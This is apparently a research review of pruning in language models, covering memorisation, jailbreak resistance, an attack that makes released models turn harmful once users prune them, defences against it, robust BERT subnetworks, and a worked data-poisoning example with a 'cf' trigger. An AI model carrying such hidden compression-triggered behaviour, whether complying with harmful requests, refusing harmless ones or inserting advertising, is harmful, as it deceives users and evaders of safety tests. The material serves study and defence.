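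They used magnitude pruning throughout, removing 10% or 15% of the weights from the smallest model and 35% or 45% from the largest. The "layer by layer" variant removes the same share of weights from every layer, while "global" removes the smallest weights regardless of layer. The other variants prune only the attention layers, the first quarter of the layers or the last quarter. Each cell gives the percentage of sequences that were extractable, then the perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Both figures are averages over the two pruning levels.

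| Parameters | Unpruned | Layer by layer | Global | Attention only | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.65 / 24.4 | 0.16 / 28.5 | 0.12 / 29.2 | 0.08 / 34.8 | 0.12 / 30.2 | 0.10 / 29.0 |
| 410M | 1.0 / 14.8 | 0.38 / 19.6 | 0.35 / 20.2 | 0.21 / 23.4 | 0.36 / 20.4 | 0.30 / 19.9 |
| 2.8B | 1.5 / 9.3 | 0.69 / 9.9 | 0.48 / 10.0 | 0.30 / 12.9 | 0.69 / 11.0 | 0.50 / 10.0 |
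| 6.9B | 1.8 / 8.2 | 1.2 / 9.0 | 0.9 / 9.0 | 0.6 / 11.0 | 0.8 / 9.4 | 0.7 / 9.0 |
| 12B | 2.2 / 7.4 | 1.6 / 8.1 | 1.4 / 8.2 | 0.8 / 10.8 | 1.2 / 8.8 | 1.0 / 8.3 |

Pruning only the attention layers removed the largest share of memorised text, between 64% and 88%, but raised perplexity by a third or more. Pruning the last quarter of the layers looks like a better trade-off. In the 12B model, it more than halved the share of text that could be extracted and raised perplexity by 12%.

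The exact figures are not very reliable. For the smallest model, 0.65% of 5,000 sequences is only about 33. The detailed results also give two different figures for the unpruned 410M model, about 1.5% in the comparison with lighter pruning and about 0.5% in the comparison with heavier pruning, although it should be the same model in both. Pruning lowered the share in each comparison, so the direction of the effect is probably right.

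Extraction may also have fallen simply because exact recall is fragile. If pruning changes the most likely token at only 2% of positions, a 50-token passage survives intact with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. The other 64% no longer count as extractable, even if they differ from the original by a single word and still reveal somebody's address. Gupta and colleagues recommend pruning as a baseline defence against membership inference (working out whether a given text was in the training data), but they didn't test any such attack.

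In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) give better evidence that pruning can weaken memorisation specifically. They trained an on-off switch for every attention head, rewarding the model for predicting Wikipedia text well with as few heads as possible. They did not use memorised passages to decide which heads to remove. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this removed 729 of 1,200 heads, and the number of 50-token passages the model could complete fell from 4,800 to 1,103. Perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.2. Removing 729 heads at random reduced recall about as much but raised perplexity to 147.

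In Pythia 2.8B, pruning also cut the preferred next token's lead over the second choice from 8.8 to 3.6 on memorised passages, but only from 2.0 to 1.9 on other text. General damage to the model wouldn't obviously cause such an uneven drop, although the lead on memorised passages was much larger to begin with.

The improvement in perplexity is less impressive than it sounds, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the heads using the same kind of text they measured perplexity on. They did not report how these pruned models did on anything else. They also warn that a lower count does not guarantee privacy, since longer prompts or random sampling might still extract the passages.

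### Does light pruning make a model harder to jailbreak?

In 2024, pruning looked as though it might help language models resist jailbreaks. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used the pruning method Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter chat models. They inserted 225 harmful tasks into each of ten jailbreak prompts, such as an instruction to play a character with no morals, and counted refusals.

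Llama 2 Chat, the safest model to begin with, improved most. Its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. The benefit peaked at 20% sparsity, and at 30% the model refused less often than before pruning. Vicuna 1.3 improved moderately and Mistral Instruct v0.2 hardly at all. Llama 2's abilities declined only slightly at 20% sparsity. Its MMLU score fell from 48.3% to 47.5% and its grade-school maths score from 19.7% to 18.2%.

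Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning acts as a regulariser, making the model less sensitive to the odd framing of a jailbreak. In Llama 2, after pruning, a larger share of the attention from words in the harmful request went to other words in that request. This share also peaked at 20% pruning.

Their other tests offer weaker support. They put harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, into the same ten jailbreak prompts. The unpruned Llama 2 already refused 5,699 of the 5,720 resulting prompts, and pruning raised this to 5,706 at best. They tested GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that breaks the model's refusals, on only ten requests per model. It succeeded on four without pruning, none at 30% sparsity and four again at 40%. They call the 30% result statistically significant (p = 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.09.

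Later tests haven't found a general benefit from light pruning. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful prompts to six chat models before and after magnitude pruning at 10% and 20%. They emphasise the prompts that a model refused before pruning but not after, which ranged from 0% to 14% of the set, and conclude that compression systematically weakens safeguards.

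Their own figures, however, don't show that light pruning made the models more compliant overall. They report how many outcomes changed in either direction, so subtracting the lost refusals gives the number of new ones. Over all six models, pruning at 20% lost 44 refusals and gained 40, and pruning at 10% lost 28 and gained 35. Light pruning changed which requests the models refused far more than it changed the total number of refusals. Some of the changes may not be real, because the detector counted any answer containing words such as "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal, including a harmful answer with a warning attached. Still, a user can't assume that a pruned model will refuse every request the original refused.

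Heavier pruning is usually harmful. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights from Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, with ordinary instructions as calibration data. Strings designed to defeat refusals then worked 24% of the time on Llama 2, up from 9%, and 13% on Llama 3, up from 1%. When the calibration data consisted of harmful requests and refusals instead, the rates were 13% and 4%. Wanda evidently keeps more of what the model needs for refusing when the calibration data contains refusals.

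Even at 50% sparsity, the effect depends on the model. On von Rad and colleagues' combined safety measure, where 100 means no change, Llama 3.1 8B scored 100.7 after pruning with Wanda, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 76.7. Yet Qwen kept 90% of its factual knowledge, compared with 84% for Llama. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the rank correlation between retained ability and retained safety was −0.04, so a good score on ability tests doesn't help predict safety.

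A heavily pruned model can also appear safe because its output no longer makes sense. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Perplexity* that the toxicity scores of Llama 2 fell almost to zero under heavy magnitude pruning, when its output was no longer language. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports genuine refusals and incoherent output separately for models that handle images and text. As Wanda pruning increased from 10% to 50%, harmful answers fell from 61.6% to 56.1%, but genuine refusals also fell, from 37.0% to 22.0%. Incoherent output made up the difference, rising from 1.4% to 22.0%.

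Nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment with the same jailbreak prompts and pruning confined to attention layers, so the result for Llama 2 may well be real, but it can't be relied on for other models.

### Models that turn harmful when pruned

All of this assumes that nobody has prepared the model for pruning. In image networks, an attacker who expects pruning can make a backdoor survive it. In language models, an attacker can make pruning itself trigger the bad behaviour, as Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*. The published model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves once a user prunes it with standard software, without further action by the attacker.

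The experiments covered five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and the three pruning methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The attacker did not know which method, sparsity or calibration data the user would choose. Pruning set off one of three behaviours: complying with harmful requests (with a success rate of up to 95.7%), refusing harmless ones (up to 98.7%) or inserting a brand name into answers (up to 99.5%).

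The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that three of the models each complied with, before and after pruning with Wanda. The clean models are the untampered originals.

| Model | Version | Unpruned | 20% removed | 50% removed | 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | clean | 7.7 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | attacked | 9.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | clean | 7.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
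| Llama 3.1 8B | attacked | 2.0 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 63.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | clean | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 21.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | attacked | 3.0 | 91.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |

Before pruning, the attacked Llama model looked safer than the original. Pruning at 20% made almost no difference to the clean models but removed nearly all resistance from the attacked ones. This is the most awkward result for anybody who hoped to prune for protection, because Hasan and colleagues saw the greatest benefit at that level.

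SparseGPT weakened the attack in several cases. It had the most effect on the brand name inserted into Llama 3.1's answers, which appeared in only 4.7% of them after 2:4 pruning.

### What helped against it

Egashira and colleagues tried several defences against the version that complies with harmful requests. The first was to calibrate with 512 harmful requests and refusals instead of Wikipedia text. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, this cut the attack's success rate from 36.0% to 0.1% on Llama, from 89.3% to 1.0% on OLMo and from 86.7% to 3.7% on Qwen. Average scores on five ability tests were three to four points lower than with ordinary calibration.

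With Wanda, the same data made hardly any difference, leaving success between 86.7% and 93.3%. The formulas suggest that this is because Wanda uses the calibration data only to decide which weights to delete, while SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output on that data close to what it was before. The downloaded model still refuses harmful requests, so keeping the outputs close to the original would help preserve those refusals.

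The test also favoured the defence, because the calibration examples came from the same collection as the attacker's data. The defender has to guess what to protect. Refusals are an obvious choice, but a user who had never thought of hidden advertising would have no reason to include examples that guard against it.

The second defence was to put back 5% of the model's weights after pruning, so that the user removes 45% instead of 50%. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

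| Model | Method | Ordinary pruning | Right weights restored | User's best guess restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | SparseGPT | 36.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | Wanda | 92.3 | 1.3 | 35.7 |
| OLMo 2 | SparseGPT | 89.3 | 2.7 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 | Wanda | 80.7 | 5.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | SparseGPT | 86.7 | 3.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Wanda | 93.0 | 14.0 | 75.3 |

Restoring the right weights almost stops the attack, but identifying them requires pruning scores from the model before it was tampered with. A user who has only the tampered model can restore the weights that now score lowest, but this is much less effective. If the upload is a modified version of a well-known public model, the user could perhaps calculate the scores on the public original. Egashira and colleagues didn't test this.

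On Qwen2.5, fine-tuning the pruned model on general instructions improved its abilities but left the attack intact. When half the training examples were refusals of harmful requests, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero within five training steps, but this approach again requires the user to know what is wrong. Compressing the pruned model further through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, did little to stop the attack. On one model, its success rate was 76.7% before quantization and 69.3% to 75.7% after.

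### Testing the model that will actually run

Safety tests on a downloaded model therefore don't carry over to the pruned copy. Li, Huang and their co-workers recommend repeating the tests after every such change, and the attack by Egashira and colleagues supports that advice. Tests on one compressed version don't carry over to another either. *All-in-One* (2026) reports that a model built to misbehave after pruning did so 67% of the time after 20% Wanda pruning but only 8% after 4-bit quantization. A model built to misbehave after quantization did so 96% of the time after quantization but only 1% after pruning.

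Retesting should easily catch the attack on refusals. The pruned model complies with most harmful requests without a trigger, so a few dozen such requests would expose it. Anyone who read the answers would notice a brand name in nearly every one just as easily, though a test of refusals alone would miss it. *All-in-One* also covers a harder case, in which compression activates a backdoor that still needs a trigger. A user who retests such a model with ordinary prompts might find nothing wrong.

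## Pruned BERT classifiers that resist adversarial text

Researchers have also used pruning to protect classifiers from adversarial examples, which need no backdoor. TextFooler, a standard attack program, finds the words that matter most to the prediction and swaps them for synonyms until the label changes. It might turn "inventive filmmaker" into "shrewd scriptwriter". TextBugger also misspells words, and BERT-Attack uses replacements that BERT predicts.

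Success against planted triggers is weak evidence that a pruned classifier will resist adversarial text. An attacker fixes a trigger before releasing the model, so a defender can stop the attack by breaking the trigger's path through the network. TextFooler attacks the pruned model and chooses new words for every text, so when pruning blocks one route to a wrong label, it searches for another. Its edits also use ordinary words, which the model processes with active heads and neurons, while fine-pruning and PURE remove inactive ones. Conversely, a classifier that handles synonyms well may still contain a backdoor triggered by "cf", because neither the original reviews nor the reworded ones activate it.

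Defenders against adversarial text can measure their model's accuracy under attack by running TextFooler on it, which gives them an advantage over defenders who face an unknown backdoor trigger.

### A mask trained on perturbed text

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains small subnetworks that do about as well as the whole when trained alone from the same starting weights. Researchers call them winning tickets, and had found them in BERT at sparsities of 40% to 90%. But ordinary tickets withstand attacks worse than the full model. Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, searched for tickets that withstand them better. Their method has four steps:

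1. Fine-tune BERT on the task in the ordinary way.
2. Keep those weights fixed and learn a mask, with one value between 0 and 1 per weight, while perturbing the embeddings of the training texts.
3. Delete the weights that the mask favours least, until the network reaches the desired sparsity.
4. Return the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tune them in the ordinary way, without perturbations.

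With $\theta$ for the weights, $m$ for the mask, $x$ for the embedded text, $y$ for its label and $\delta$ for the perturbation, step 2 solves

$$\min_m\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta;\,m\odot\theta),\,y\big)\Big]+\lambda R(m).$$

The inner maximum finds the most harmful perturbation no larger than $\epsilon$. The penalty $R(m)$ estimates the share of weights that the mask keeps, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Perturbing embeddings stands in for swapping words. "Inventive" can't be changed gradually into "shrewd", but synonyms often have similar embeddings, so a model that tolerates small shifts in the embedding should tolerate many swaps.

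A made-up classifier with two weights shows why the perturbation changes which weights are worth keeping. It multiplies the inputs 1 and 0.2 by the weights 1 and 3 and adds the results. If the total is above zero, it outputs "positive", which is the correct label for this input. An attacker can change each input by up to 0.5.

| Weights kept | Score on clean text | Worst score under attack |
|---|---|---|
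| 1 and 3 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 1 only | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 only | 0.6 | −0.9 |

All three versions classify the clean text correctly, but only the second withstands the attack. The larger weight greatly increases what the attacker can do while only slightly raising the clean score. Magnitude pruning would keep that weight because of its size.

Zheng and colleagues compared their tickets with two methods that train all of BERT to be robust. FreeLB trains on adversarially perturbed embeddings, and InfoBERT adds penalties based on information theory. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent. The tickets had 20% of their weights pruned for IMDB, 40% for AG News and 30% for SST-2.

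| Method | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.1 / 12.2 | 94.7 / 14.9 | 92.0 / 5.0 |
| Ordinary ticket | 94.0 / 7.2 | 93.7 / 11.0 | 92.1 / 4.1 |
| FreeLB | 94.8 / 27.2 | 95.2 / 24.3 | 91.6 / 14.4 |
| InfoBERT | 95.2 / 32.4 | 94.4 / 25.1 | 92.1 / 18.3 |
| Robust ticket | 93.8 / 55.6 | 94.9 / 28.5 | 90.9 / 26.7 |

The robust ticket's lead is very large on the long reviews of IMDB and small on AG News. It has no lead against TextBugger on SST-2, where it scores 42.1% and FreeLB scores 42.4%. Even the best accuracy under attack is far below clean accuracy.

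These were also the best sparsities for robustness in a search from 10% to 90%. As pruning gets heavier, accuracy under attack rises, then falls faster than clean accuracy, until the robust ticket is no better than an ordinary one.

### Finding the subnetwork early

In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) found that searching for a robust ticket took about two and a half times as long as PGD, a standard form of adversarial training that was 7 to 10 times slower than ordinary fine-tuning. But they also found that the choice of which heads and neurons to keep settles very early in adversarial training, long before the weights do.

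The EarlyRobust method gives every attention head and feed-forward neuron an importance coefficient. It trains these coefficients together with BERT's weights on perturbed embeddings, with a penalty that pushes the coefficients towards zero. Twenty times per epoch (one pass through the training data), it lists the components it would remove. The search ends once the list has nearly stopped changing, typically after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs. EarlyRobust then removes a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, resets the rest to their pre-trained values and fine-tunes them normally for ten epochs.

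The table gives accuracy under TextFooler in per cent, and training speed relative to PGD.

| Method | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 11.8 | 28.6 | 17.9 | 6.8–10.1 |
| PGD | 30.2 | 36.8 | 18.1 | 1 |
| FreeLB | 35.0 | 34.8 | 29.4 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Robust ticket | 58.6 | 35.2 | 28.6 | 0.4 |
| EarlyRobust | 63.8 | 41.0 | 28.8 | 7.0–13.7 |

EarlyRobust trained faster than even ordinary BERT on all three datasets, because most of its training happens on a smaller network. Its clean accuracy stayed within about half a point of ordinary BERT's, and was slightly higher on SST-2. However, PGD was more robust to TextBugger on AG News, with 56.4% accuracy under attack compared with 50.0% for EarlyRobust.

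In the rerun, the robust tickets' lead over ordinary BERT held up on IMDB but fell by about half on AG News (from 13.6 points to 6.6) and SST-2 (from 21.7 to 10.7), mainly because ordinary BERT did much better this time. Xi and colleagues trained it for ten epochs, and longer training may by itself make a classifier harder to fool.

### Pruning without retraining

Using either kind of ticket means discarding BERT's fine-tuned weights and retraining after pruning. In *Towards Robust Pruning*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2023) instead make a full-size model robust first, then try to prune it without changing what it computes.

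In the first stage, they fine-tune BERT up to ten times with different settings, using adversarial training in five of the runs. They rank the resulting models by accuracy under attack and average the weights of those that improve the combined model.

The second stage prunes one layer at a time, using 256 to 1,024 calibration sentences. Like SparseGPT, it deletes the weights that matter least to the layer's output and adjusts the others to compensate. It differs in how it treats errors from the layers below. By the time the method reaches a given layer, pruning has already changed that layer's inputs from $X$ to $\hat X$, so the old weights no longer give the old output $Y$. The method therefore first refits the layer by least squares,

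$$\bar W=(\hat X^{\top}\hat X)^{-1}\hat X^{\top}Y,$$

and then prunes $\bar W$ instead of the original weights. Each layer thus gets a chance to correct errors made before it.

Each cell again gives clean accuracy and accuracy under TextFooler.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 92.3 / 12.7 | 95.1 / 7.4 | 94.7 / 19.1 |
| FreeLB | 91.5 / 28.3 | 94.3 / 36.2 | 94.8 / 37.8 |
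| Averaged model, unpruned | 91.4 / 30.4 | 95.2 / 44.4 | 94.4 / 48.5 |
| 30% removed | 90.2 / 42.3 | 94.6 / 57.3 | 93.8 / 48.6 |
| 50% removed | 88.3 / 43.1 | 94.2 / 53.2 | 93.4 / 48.5 |
| 87.5% removed | 85.6 / 37.6 | 91.6 / 35.6 | 92.4 / 41.3 |

The right baseline for the half-size model is the averaged model it was pruned from, because a comparison with ordinary BERT also credits pruning with the gains from averaging. On AG News, pruning half the weights added nothing to accuracy under attack. On IMDB, it added 8.8 points to the 37.0 already gained in the first stage. On SST-2, it added 12.7 points to the 17.7 already gained, but clean accuracy fell by three points.

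BERT-large, with about three times as many parameters, showed the same pattern. Removing half its weights raised accuracy under attack by 10.7 points on SST-2 and 7.4 on IMDB, but lowered it by 3.0 on AG News. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to a regularising effect of sparsity. They didn't expect their method to be practical for models with billions of parameters, because the computing resources it needs grow steeply with the width of each layer.

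### Removing a direction instead of weights

A later defence leaves every weight in place and deletes part of what the model computes. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) take the vectors that the last layer produces for the tokens of a text and remove the direction in which those vectors are largest overall. (They call the method PuRe, but it has nothing to do with the head-pruning defence PURE.) With the token vectors as the rows of $X$ and $v_1$ for that direction, known as the leading principal component, the operation is

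$$X\leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}.$$

If a text had two tokens, with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the leading direction would be the first coordinate, and removing it would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction is recalculated for each text, so deleting a fixed set of weights could not have the same effect. Wang and colleagues argue that common words line up with the leading direction, giving attackers a predictable target to exploit. After removing this direction, the model combines the remaining vectors through a simple attention step without trainable weights. Training is ordinary fine-tuning with these operations in place, and takes about 1.2 times as long.

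On SST-2, the method raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4% and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.2 points. Under the same attack, PGD reached 12.6% and FreeLB reached 10.8%. The method's gain was at least as large as that of the robust tickets on this dataset, and it used no perturbed training.

Removing the direction explains only part of the result. Alone it gave 10.3%, while the attention step alone gave 16.1%. Much also depends on how the method finds $v_1$. The standard version uses a fast, randomized approximation. Replacing it with an exact calculation lowered accuracy under attack from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes attacks harder to construct. If so, some of the protection may come from disrupting TextFooler's search, which compares the model's outputs for slightly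 different texts. An attacker might get past it by running each text through the model several times and averaging the outputs.

The method helped Qwen2.5 much less. Removing one direction raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2%. Removing five lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%, while accuracy under attack barely improved further. One explanation is that Qwen2.5 spreads its dominant features over several directions, whereas BERT concentrates them in one. All the models in these tests had fewer than a billion parameters.

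### Larger and newer classifiers

For larger models, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more about related operations than robust tickets. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) compressed Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B by low-rank factorization, which replaces a weight matrix with two thinner ones that keep only its largest singular directions. They tested the models on altered versions of SST-2 and two other datasets, and report that compression generally improved robustness to adversarial text.

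They measure robustness by the drop in accuracy from clean to altered text, so a damaged model can look more robust even if it gets more of the altered texts wrong. For example, a hypothetical model that falls from 95% to 55% drops 40 points, while one that falls from 80% to 50% drops only 30. The altered texts also came from an existing collection, AdvGLUE++, so they were not tailored to the compressed models as TextFooler's would be.

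*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) looked for the attention heads that attacks exploit in classifiers of toxic text. In Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier built on a large language model, four of the five most vulnerable heads were in the first two layers. The heads that mattered most for clean text were in layers 7 to 14, and the two top-ten lists had no head in common. Such separation makes pruning attractive, but the lists overlapped in every other classifier tested. In RoBERTa, switching off the two most vulnerable heads did more harm on clean text as the share of toxic comments rose, which suggests that these heads also help to recognise toxicity.

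These attacks may be becoming less effective. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic edits, such as synonym swaps and distracting sentences, barely affect Jev, a recent model built for making decisions. A large gain in BERT's robustness to TextFooler may not matter much for a model that TextFooler hardly affects, though attackers can still look for other weaknesses.

Accuracy under attack likely understates how well all these models work, including the unpruned ones, because some altered inputs no longer deserve their original labels. *DecisionRobust* (2026) checked for this and had to discard many apparent attack successes. The BERT experiments probably contain similar cases. For example, Li and colleagues print an altered review that reads "it's a bewitching and often repercussions journey", and its correct label is debatable.

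### How much the perturbed training contributed

The two ticket methods allow a direct test because both teams repeated their searches without perturbing the embeddings and also pruned at random to the same sparsity. The table gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler.

| Experiment | Unpruned BERT | Random pruning | Search without perturbation | Search with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ticket, IMDB | 12.2 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 55.6 |
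| Robust ticket, AG News | 14.9 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 28.5 |
| Robust ticket, SST-2 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 26.7 |
| EarlyRobust, IMDB | 11.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 63.8 |
| EarlyRobust, AG News | 28.6 | 19.4 | 31.0 | 41.0 |
| EarlyRobust, SST-2 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 13.9 | 28.8 |

Without perturbation, pruning lowered accuracy under attack in five of the six cases. In the sixth, it accounted for 2.4 of the 12.4 points gained. So nearly all the benefit depends on the perturbed training. The final fine-tuning in both methods uses only clean text, so the perturbations act by determining which parts of BERT are kept.

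Training with an adversarial loss isn't enough without a suitable way of choosing which parts of the model to prune. When Zheng and colleagues kept the adversarial loss but replaced the learned mask with repeated magnitude pruning, accuracy under attack was only 15.1% on IMDB, 16.1% on AG News and 6.2% on SST-2. Adversarial training of the full model did better on every dataset.

It is also unclear whether the weights need to be deleted. Zheng and colleagues kept BERT at full size but gave random starting values to the weights that the mask would have deleted. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the SST-2 classifier got 27.5% of texts right under attack, against 26.7% for the ticket, which had trained for three. On that dataset, discarding some of BERT's pre-trained values seems to have mattered more than having fewer weights. The smaller structure did matter on IMDB, where the full-size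 version reached only 18.6%, against the ticket's 55.6%.

This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' theory of their own method, that a pruned model's robustness is proportional to the pre-trained knowledge it keeps. They show that their pruned model's internal vectors stay close to those of the averaged model. But they had already made the averaged model robust, and a close copy of it should be robust too, whatever the source of that robustness. Half the candidates for averaging had used adversarial training, and FreeLB alone did almost as well as the average on SST-2. Perturbed training probably explains a good part of their gains too, though they did not test this by averaging only ordinarily trained models.

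Conventional pruning of the same averaged model removed most of its robustness. At 50% sparsity, repeated magnitude pruning cut its accuracy under attack from 30.4% to 4.8% on SST-2 and from 48.5% to 7.1% on AG News. Clean accuracy rose slightly on both datasets, so measuring it alone would not reveal the loss. Adding FreeLB recovered only two or three points of accuracy under attack. Xi and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed equal shares of heads and neurons from every layer instead of letting the shares vary. On IMDB, accuracy under attack fell from 63.8% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.5%.

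*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how this can happen in a toy model with two layers of two heads each. Two of the heads can each be removed on their own without lowering clean accuracy from 100%. A gradient rule would remove the one whose gradient is close to zero, but this lowered accuracy to 90% under the larger perturbations tested, while removing the other head kept it at 100%.

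Retraining may also cause some of the damage, since magnitude pruning retrains the model and the method of Li and colleagues does not. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested this on adversarially trained image networks. Fine-tuning after pruning made robustness fall much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning was itself adversarial.

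## Combining pruning with data augmentation in text classifiers

Most pruning methods retrain the model afterwards, so the result also depends on the retraining data. Data augmentation, which adds altered training texts, is an easy way to change this data. People mainly use it to improve accuracy, whereas pruning usually reduces accuracy slightly, so combining the two might produce a classifier that is both more accurate and more robust.

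### What augmentation does alone

*EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) introduced four simple edits that became a standard baseline for text data augmentation. It replaces words with synonyms, inserts synonyms at random positions, swaps words or deletes them. Each of the first three edits is applied $n=\alpha l$ times to a sentence of $l$ words, or twice for a 20-word sentence with $\alpha=0.1$. Wei and Zou tested EDA on five classification tasks with two kinds of small network that had no pre-training. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

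| Training examples | Without EDA | With EDA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| 2,000 | 84.6 | 85.4 |
| 5,000 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| All available | 87.8 | 88.6 |

Data augmentation helps most when data is scarce. For 500 examples, Wei and Zou recommend 16 altered copies of each, but these copies are not independent examples. In *Batch Aggregation*, Hui and Wen (2025) add a layer that pools results from copies of the same text, and report accuracy improvements of up to 10–29% on specialised datasets.

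Wei and Zou expected EDA to help much less with models like BERT, which have already learned from a great deal of text. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested EDA on RoBERTa-large in *SALAD*. Accuracy fell slightly, from 94.13% to 93.58%, on film reviews like those in the training data. But it rose from 79.41% to 89.73% on SST-2, which the model had not trained on, and from 73.04% to 81.24% on tweets. So a pre-trained model can still gain a lot from augmentation, though a test set that resembles its training data may not show it.

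Data augmentation can make a text classifier less accurate on slightly edited text. Bae and colleagues trained a detector of sexist text and tested it on sentences that people had edited just enough to remove the sexism. Easy data augmentation (EDA) lowered accuracy on these sentences from 49.23% to 37.69%, perhaps because it trains a model to keep its answer when a few words change, even though those words can determine whether a sentence is sexist. Training on similar human edits, with the labels changed to match, raised accuracy to 91.80%. However, EDA helped slightly on film reviews edited to reverse their sentiment.

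Augmentation that raises clean accuracy doesn't always make a classifier more robust to attack. In tests on DistilBERT with one altered copy of each news article, EDA raised clean accuracy from 90.0% to 90.8% but lowered accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that swaps synonyms, from 17.0% to 14.8%. Under PWWS, another synonym-swapping attack, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.6%. On the same articles, copies made with antonyms and words of opposite sentiment did better under both attacks, with 19.8% under TextFooler and 37.2% under PWWS, and gave 90.5% clean accuracy. The best version of that method raised accuracy under TextFooler from 72.4% to 89.3% in detecting text-message spam, but lowered it from 23.2% to 21.1% in telling opinions from facts. Antonyms would be a poor choice for film reviews, where swapping "good" for "bad" makes the label wrong.

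A defender can also add an attack program's output to the training data. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022) reports that this improved robustness to that attack but not to others. One of the two attacks it used was SCPN, the paraphrasing network that is also used to plant syntax triggers. In *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, however, Xu found that training on the output of an attack that replaces a single word also helped against other attacks. Protection probably carries over better between attacks that make similar edits.

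### Where the altered text goes in

A defender can use augmented text at several points in a pruning procedure, with different effects. Fine-tuning on it before scoring any components changes the model itself. A classifier that has learned to recognise more synonyms may use more of its neurons, so fewer may look safe to prune.

Using altered text only to score components does not change the weights, but it can change the order in which components are pruned. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 on ordinary reviews and 4 on sentences that open with a subordinate clause. Fine-pruning with only ordinary reviews would remove it early because its mean activation is zero. If a quarter of the scoring texts are paraphrases with that opening, the mean rises to 1 and the neuron may survive. That is good if the neuron helps the model read unusual sentences, but bad if it carries a syntax backdoor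 that pruning would otherwise have removed.

In retraining, the same paraphrases should instead weaken the backdoor. They activate the neuron, so its weights receive a gradient, and their correct labels contradict the planted rule. A defender who suspects a syntax trigger might therefore do better to score components on ordinary text and keep the paraphrases for retraining. For a trigger like "cf", it matters less where the paraphrases are used, because a paraphraser is unlikely to add "cf" at either stage.

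Finding the robust tickets in BERT required altered inputs only for choosing which weights to keep. Work on removing backdoors from image networks has instead used augmentation during fine-tuning. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes one method that adds random noise to clean images to try to move the weights further than plain fine-tuning would. *DeepSweep* (2020) suggests deleting, inserting and shuffling words as the equivalent for text, but leaves testing them to future work.

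### Augmenting poisoned data

So far the defender's data has been clean. If someone has poisoned it, augmentation copies the poison along with everything else.

In an invented dataset of 1,000 reviews, 100 negative reviews contain "cf" and are labelled "positive". A defender adds three paraphrases of every review and keeps the labels, which gives 4,000 reviews, 400 of them mislabelled. If paraphrasing deletes "cf" from 240 of the 300 poisoned copies, 160 reviews still contain it, all labelled "positive". The planted rule has no exceptions, so the model can learn it as easily as before. The other 240 copies are negative reviews with the wrong label.

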